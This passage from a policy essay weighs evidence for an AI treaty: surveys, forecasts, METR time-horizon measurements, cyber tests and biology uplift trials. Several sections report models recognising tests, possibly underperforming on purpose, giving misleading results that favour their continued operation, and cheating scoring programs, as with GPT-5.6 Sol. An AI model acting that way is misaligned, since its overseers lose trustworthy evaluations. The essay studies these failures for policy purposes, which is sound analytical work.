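The panel lists seven areas as examples of where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Economists don't know whether AI's gains on single tasks will add up to economy-wide gains, or what will happen to employment. There is no standard way to measure AI's environmental impact, and the effects of its supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware, need more study. Research on individuals and society covers single points in time, not the cumulative effect of years of use. The other two areas, biological and chemical misuse and whether governance works, matter most for a treaty.

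On biological and chemical misuse, the panel says studies show that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using bioengineered agents. But it says the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic, "remain poorly understood". The harm is therefore plausible, but there is no reliable estimate of how likely it is. Quoting only one of these findings can make the panel sound alarmed or dismissive.

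The lack of evidence about governance is more of a problem for supporters of a treaty. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from legislation to company codes of ethics, but their effects are rarely measured, and some have no tools for measuring them. Nobody therefore has good evidence of B, the loss that a rule on AI would prevent. There is no good evidence that voluntary commitments work either, which weakens the case for them too. This lack of evidence is a reason to build measurement into any new rule from the start.

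The list only gives examples, so the absence of loss of control doesn't show that the panel is confident about that risk. The panel says elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

The panel also leaves out military AI, because the General Assembly limited its work to civilian uses. It applies this limit to chemical and biological misuse too, so it can consider a terrorist group's attempt to make a pathogen but not a state's weapons programme. This is a serious omission for treaty negotiators, because military advantage may well be a state's main reason for refusing limits on its best models or inspections of its data centres.

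Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a broadly favourable Chinese response, praises the panel for admitting what it doesn't know. It argues that governments should neither wait until problems are fully exposed nor act hastily without shared evidence. It also asks for more work on who is liable when an AI agent causes damage and on how countries could verify each other's conduct, both of which a binding rule would need to address.

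### Agreement on what to study

Experts agree more readily about research than about policy. In May 2026, AI companies, government safety institutes, academics and civil society groups met in Singapore to set priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei.

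They divided the research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, keeping control of systems in use, and making society better able to withstand failures. They made the last a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. To address loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, red lines precise enough to apply in practice, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

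The contributors agreed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This gives some support to the third part of the test, because it suggests that rules could reduce harm without new science. On the fourth part, the contributors say only that coalitions usually deal with AI risks better than a single company or country. A coalition can share research without a treaty, and rivals may share research more readily than they accept limits on their products.

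### What AI researchers think

In October 2023, the best-known survey of AI researchers collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of the respondents said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The answers varied widely. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

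Critics object to both the sample and the questions. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, so roughly one in seven replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. (He was later a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report.)

Survey forecasts of AI progress have varied with the wording of the question and from one year to the next. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see how both answers could be right. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in a similar survey the year before.

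AI Impacts, which ran the survey, accepts in its *FAQ* that the answers are sensitive to framing. It says that it keeps every version of a question for that reason and reports the differences. It also compared the demographics of people who replied with those of people who did not. These are good practices, and they answer the charge that AI Impacts is hiding the problem, but a government still can't tell from them whether to use 2047 or 2116.

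*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by researchers at University College London that did not ask for probabilities. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. About 7.6% started the survey, and the final analysis covers 4,260. One open question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk.

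O'Donovan and colleagues see that low figure as a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term dangers, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. They sorted the answers into about 50 categories, which separated some similar worries. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, and 1.0% named human disempowerment. The question also asked for a single greatest worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

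Researchers can be both optimistic and worried about AI. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Whether people with both views would support a rule might depend on how much of the benefit it gave up to reduce the risks.

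### What forecasters expect

Repeated surveys can show whether opinion is changing, and near-term forecasts can soon be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected both since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026.

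For one question, experts and superforecasters forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8 and about the same chance to the two higher levels combined (24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10). Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

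The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined, roughly, as an affordable system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecasts were a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

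| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task that AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

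The forecast for the end of 2026 soon looked too low. The measure, produced by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. If task lengths kept doubling every four to seven months, as in the study that the UN panel cites, they would reach eight hours between late October 2026 and late February 2027, whereas the median expert had forecast 2030. Together with the 13-year shift in the earlier survey, this suggests that experts have tended to underestimate the speed of progress.

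None of these published results estimates the probability of catastrophe. A technology as important as agriculture could do great good or great harm, and more than half of the experts expected the effect on the United States to be positive. But faster progress raises d, the share of a rule's benefit that governments lose by waiting.

Even careful forecasters can mislead readers about what a number means. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked them what share of panellists would later choose that scenario as the closest match to events. An expert could be sure that most panellists would choose a slower scenario and still expect 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

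### Can anyone estimate the chance of catastrophe?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, an official assessment, and Kapoor belonged to its writing group.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no reliable basis for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, but extinction caused by AI has no precedent, and no other event is similar enough to stand in for it. Engineers can use well-tested physics to work out when a bridge will fail, but there is no such theory of how advanced AI will behave or how societies will respond. That leaves personal judgement, and expressing it as a number can make a guess look like a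 measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments need reasons that citizens can examine, rather than a stranger's hunch, before they restrict people's freedom.

Personal judgement might still deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record, but a record is very hard to build for rare events. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 5%. If no catastrophe happens, the first person had given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 95%. The result favours the first by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1, which is almost no evidence. We would need many similar cases to tell which of them forecasts better, and we have at most one.

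One reply is that governments make a judgement about p even if they don't state a number, because rejecting a rule implies that p is below the rule's threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities. That favours duties to report and test over bans, much as the arithmetic in the last section did.

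A second reply is that forecasters can show their accuracy on nearer-term questions, such as how long a task AI will be able to complete by December. This works for forecasts about the speed of progress. It is less clear that someone who forecasts software benchmarks well can also judge whether a very capable system would act against its developers, or whether people could stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median of 5% is too unreliable to justify an expensive ban. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high, so their argument doesn't show that the danger is small, and a lower figure such as 0.1% would need its own evidence.

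### What disagreement means for a rule

Experts who disagree about how likely a hazard is may still agree about a rule, provided their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold at which the rule becomes worthwhile. With the invented figures from the last section, a duty to report incidents is worthwhile if the hazard is more than 1% likely, the $50 billion rule if it is more than 2.5% likely, and a ban if it is more than 40% likely. Two experts who put the chance at 3% and 30% should therefore both support the first two rules and reject the ban, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Experts who put it at 2% and 5% are closer together but should disagree about the $50 billion rule, because its threshold lies between their estimates.

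Whether a rule is justified also depends on how a government combines expert opinions. Suppose that nine experts put the chance at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%. The median, 0.1%, would not justify even the reporting duty, while the average, about 5.1%, would justify the $50 billion rule. If the government had no reason to trust one expert more than another, the average would be the better guide, because it reflects the chance that the tenth expert is right. But the case for the rule would then depend entirely on that expert, so it would be sensible to examine the expert's reasons next.

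Some disagreements would also remain even with better information about AI itself. The UN panel describes an exercise in which economists and others forecast the effect of AI on American productivity. Their median forecast was that AI would contribute about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if it advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was among people considering the same speed of progress, who differed about how labour markets would absorb AI.

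AI researchers are also not experts on treaties, so even full agreement among them on the first two parts of the test would leave the other two open. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked 29 policymakers, academics and other specialists in Europe about governance (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). The specialists broadly agreed that whether AI regulation lasts will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. The sample was small and almost entirely from outside industry, and the questions were mainly about EU law. But if the finding holds for treaties, a treaty may not last if negotiators agree on a text without giving anyone the staff or access to enforce it.

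## What capability evaluations can show

Capability evaluations test directly what AI can do, instead of relying on people's opinions as surveys do. Testers give a model a task, possibly a dangerous one, and check the result. This is firmer evidence than a forecast, and it bears mainly on the first of the four questions, whether the hazard is real. But the score depends on many choices the testers make, and estimating risk from it requires further assumptions.

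### How a capability becomes a number

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). It is the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

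METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the testers produce the number:

1. They choose the tasks. From January 2026 the suite had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. They time people. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averages the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates instead.
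3. They set up the model. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and see what happens. They adjust the scaffold on a few practice tasks to remove failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
4. They run the tests. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can produce. Reviewers look for cheating and change the scores where they find it.
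5. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need, and read off the point where the chance is 50%.
6. They estimate the uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times with randomly redrawn sets of tasks and attempts.

The curve has a simple form. If a person needs time t and the model's horizon is h, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

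where β describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50% horizon at about 17.4 hours and the 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours, which makes β roughly 0.8. The same curve then gives a 91% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on tasks of about 98 hours. So a horizon of 17 hours doesn't mean that anyone can hand the model two days' work and expect to get it back finished.

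A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest figure

METR's newest measurements date from 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR added much longer tasks to measure this, but most of the human times for the new suite are estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that these capabilities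 are also getting harder to measure.

The difficulty was already visible in the figures for earlier models, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
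| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The intervals for the strongest models are so wide because the test was close to saturation, the point at which models solve nearly every task and the test can no longer show which strong model is better. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human times were also uncertain, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours.

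As models approach the limit of what a test can measure, small decisions by the analysts also affect the results more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, and the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. An earlier change to the set of tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

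The trend is steadier than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A negotiator can therefore rely much more on the claim that horizons have been doubling every few months than on the claim that a given model's horizon is 12 hours.

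### Two years of negotiation

If the horizon doubles every m months, it grows during a two-year treaty negotiation by a factor of

2^(24 ÷ m)

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold in two years. It grows 64-fold if the doubling time is four months, and about 100-fold at the latest figure of 3.6 months. The best models now handle tasks of about 40 hours. If negotiators started today and took two years, and the trend held, models would by then handle tasks of about 440 hours (11 working weeks) at the seven-month rate, or 2,560 hours (more than a working year) at the four-month rate.

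The range is wide partly because the estimate depends on where the trend starts. METR's January 2026 estimates of the doubling time were 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, these rates would produce growth of about 13, 48 and 300 times. The shortest estimate is based on the fewest models, but it may be the best guide to the near future if progress has sped up.

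AI progress has already outpaced some forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that by early March a model released in February had reached about 12 hours and the forecast already looked too low. The November figure of a working week is near the top of Cotra's range, though METR measured it with a different set of tasks.

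A time horizon 64 times as long doesn't make a model 64 times as capable, let alone as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does, so claims about "exponential" improvement describe the measure and may not describe the capability. This is a fair objection to treating the curve as a law of nature, but it doesn't support writing a treaty around today's models, because week-long tasks are plainly different from five-hour ones on any scale.

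### Government tests of dangerous skills

METR's suite mostly measures general skill at computer work. Government institutes test dangerous skills more directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (UK AI Security Institute, April 2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. Developers have since released stronger models.

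The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended company. The test is more realistic for the many organisations that are not well defended.

Much of the testing in biology and chemistry measures knowledge and planning. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models had become better than people with doctorates at answering questions about failed laboratory experiments. Someone who gets a good answer must still do the physical work, and trials with human participants can examine that better than a written test can.

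National institutes have also tested models together. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. In 2025 a wider group led by Singapore and the United Kingdom tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models. That was sensible for a new field, but the joint work has so far produced more evidence about testing than about how dangerous current models are.

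### Why a low score proves little

If a model breaks into a test network, and reviewers confirm that it did so by legitimate means, then it has that capability, whatever the results of later tests. A failed attempt doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, because it could have failed for other reasons.

One is bad luck. Suppose that a model fails a task on all six attempts. A model with a 39% chance of success on each attempt would still do so about 5% of the time, so six failures are weak evidence against a success rate of, say, 20%. An attacker may also be content with a much lower rate. At 3% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. (Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent, as GPT-5's results suggest, so the real figure would probably be lower.)

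Tests can also understate a model's ability because the setup is weak. Testers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability elicitation. When METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK institute, it ran the same five unchanged models on the same tasks in both. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes in the old software to 78 in the new one, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. A criminal group with a few months might find a better setup than a testing team with two weeks, and so might ordinary users after release.

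The model may also recognise the test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats. Those models are now well out of date. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results that favour their continued operation.

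A model that recognises a test may still try its best, but it might do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous skills if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Testers look for this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model and its testing. The method is useful, but it fails if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, and testers depend on the developer for both the reasoning and the checklist answers.

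A low score can count as evidence of safety only if there is also evidence that the testers tried hard enough. How strong that evidence should be depends on the rule at stake. A government might accept a careful two-week test when deciding whether to lift a reporting duty, but it should want much stronger evidence before letting a developer publish a model's weights, because publication can't be undone.

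### When a high score misleads

High scores can also mislead, although the problems are easier to detect. A model may have seen the answers during training and be reproducing a solution it couldn't have worked out. It may also cheat, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. On METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate.

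The worst case so far was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Research & Development World gives the three results:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours.
- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
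- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR said that none of these was a robust measurement. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is as much as two years of progress at some of the rates above. A scoring convention would have determined whether a rule for models with a horizon of more than 40 hours covered GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even an honest high score may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a checkable result. In its November update, METR added open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2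 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's own capabilities index.

Company data suggest a large gap too. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the 80% horizons implied by benchmark trends were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark figures from a different index because METR had not measured the same models, and staff may give AI some tasks that nobody could finish. These problems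 make the exact ratios doubtful, but they would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

This should make governments more sceptical of predictions that AI will soon automate whole professions, but it is less reassuring about hacking. Hacking resembles a benchmark more than most office jobs do, because an attacker can check at once whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. A long attempt to build a biological weapon resembles a benchmark much less, because it involves physical materials and gives ambiguous results.

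### Who holds the evidence

Developers design many of the tests of their own models, run them before anyone else can, and choose what to publish. Outside testers have only the access that developers grant them, and the terms of that access vary, as METR's recent work shows.

| Evaluation | Access or participation | The developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post |
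| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days of remote access, under an unpaid agreement | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off the final text |
| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Non-public company information | Anthropic could redact anything that was not public |

The evaluation of Opus 5.5 was also narrow. METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policy or whether the model behaved safely. A reader who knew only that an outside organisation had tested the model could easily assume that it had checked both.

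METR's October assessment is the clearest example of governments having to take the most important part of an argument on trust. METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America reports. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This may well be true, and publishing a company's best research methods for the sake of safety could speed up the AI race. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

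Redaction isn't inevitable. In a pilot earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR judged it likely that the companies' internal models had time horizons of 16 hours or more, when the best public model had one of about 12 hours. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover such internal models.

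Staff can be another source of evidence, but company confidentiality rules limit what they can say. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers disputed that account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

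Coverage is also patchy. METR chooses which models to test, has limited staff and tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable systems. By August 2026 it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. These gaps don't necessarily mean that anyone hid anything, but a treaty can't depend on whether a non-profit organisation has time to run the tests.

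### Better tests

Private test sets would deal with leaked answers. METR already keeps some tasks private and, for open models, uses only hosting companies that keep no copy of the data. But other researchers can't check a secret test for faults, so a second institute would need to inspect it.

Deeper access would make low scores more convincing. Testers need the model's written reasoning, a version without the usual safeguards, enough time to improve the setup, and the right to publish what they find. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol included the first two. But the risk of theft or misuse grows with the number of people who can use an unguarded model, so governments might reserve this access for a few secure institutes. Requiring developers to give those institutes access would be an evidence-generating rule.

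Common standards would make results comparable across countries. They should at least cover how to score cheating, how many attempts a model gets and how to report human times that are only estimates. Fithian also suggests publishing diagnostic plots with every time horizon, so that readers can see whether longer tasks are harder for the models. Standards shouldn't fix the scaffold, because the best setup changes with each generation of models and a fixed one would soon produce low scores that meant very little. Negotiators would need such standards before they could use scores as triggers for a rule.

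### What tests say about the four questions

Evaluations can only partly establish whether the hazard is real. The UK institute's network test leaves little doubt that a model can carry out a complex attack when nobody is defending the target. But a test of ability can't show whether anyone will use a model that way, or whether a model will attack unprompted.

Capability evaluations provide little evidence of how large the hazard is. The expected damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks depends on how many people try, how much the model adds to the tools they already have, how often they break in, and what they do next. An evaluation measures part of how often they break in, under artificial conditions. If a model's success rate in a simulated network doubled, the damage could double, or it could barely change because attackers had other tools that worked just as well.

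Tests can help with the third question if researchers run the same model with and without a safeguard. A large difference would show that requiring the safeguard might reduce harm, at least until someone finds a way around it. It wouldn't show whether developers would obey the requirement.

The fourth question is mostly legal and political, but evaluations can help by showing where the capability exists. If only two American companies had models that could complete the network attack, American law could cover the whole supply. Once a Chinese developer has one too, neither government can control the supply alone. If anyone publishes the weights of such a model, an agreement between the two governments may be too late for that capability.

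## What controlled experiments show about misuse and model behaviour

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to study questions that capability evaluations leave open. In uplift trials, they measure how much a model adds to what people could already do by giving it to some people and only ordinary tools to others, then comparing the results. In scenario studies, they examine how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. They place it in a constructed situation and record whether it deceives, cheats or resists shutdown.

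### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets the model or to a control group, which usually has the internet but no AI. Random assignment should make the groups similar in other ways, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model.

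A benchmark can't measure how much a model helps a novice. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, cite a virology test on which one model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. But a novice using that model might ask the wrong questions, overlook a wrong answer, or lack the manual skill to follow a right one. The novice might also have found the answer with a search engine, in which case the model's ability adds no danger. A trial accounts for all of this, so it comes much closer to measuring the marginal risk at issue in the SB 1047 dispute.

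Some researchers use "uplift" only for harmful abilities, while others use it for any improvement in performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating which AI system a trial tested, on which people, for which outcome and against what alternative. The results below vary a great deal with all four.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the making of a virus, without being taught how to do them. Seventy-seven of the novices could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters.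 The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that it helped. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,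 so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Over the eight weeks, the people who used AI grew less confident that it was helping them, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because video conveys manual skills better than text.

The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, obstacles that would stop many real attempts. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined person might get more out of the same models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board, although Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

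### Why "no significant difference" proves little

The trial was too small to answer its main question. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. The real rates were far lower, and comparing the groups takes many more people when success is rare. They calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

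Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If a share a of people succeed without the model and a share b succeed with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or 431, participants in each group. The 7.84 follows from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. A careful researcher would recruit about 440 in each group in case a few dropped out.

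| Success rate with AI, if 5% succeed without it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | About 1,470 |
| 10% | About 430 |
| 15% | About 140 |
| 20% | About 70 |

The laboratory trial had groups of 76 and 77 people, enough to reliably detect a fourfold rise in the success rate but not a doubling. A doubling would still matter a lot to a government. Running the same eight-week schedule with 880 people would take about 137,000 hours of their time.

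Statistical significance is also the wrong standard for deciding on a rule. It limits how often researchers report effects that don't exist, regardless of the harm from missing a real one, but a government has to weigh both mistakes.

Developers can wrongly treat small trials as reassuring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for a biological threat, using either a new model called Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The developer says that the study was "not statistically significant", yet concludes that neither model offers material uplift. A small sample can't support that conclusion. Every participant used one of the two models, so even a large trial would have shown only which model helped more, not how either compares with a search engine.

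Delay is another problem. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their trial ended. If AI's ability in biology had grown as fast as the length of the software tasks it can complete, which doubled every four to seven months, models would have handled tasks two to three times as long by publication, and roughly 5 to 15 times as long by early December 2026. Nobody has shown that AI's usefulness in the laboratory follows that trend. Still, the delay makes null results much less useful than positive ones, because newer models may well have abilities that the 2025 models lacked but are unlikely to have lost any that those models had.

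### Trials on a screen

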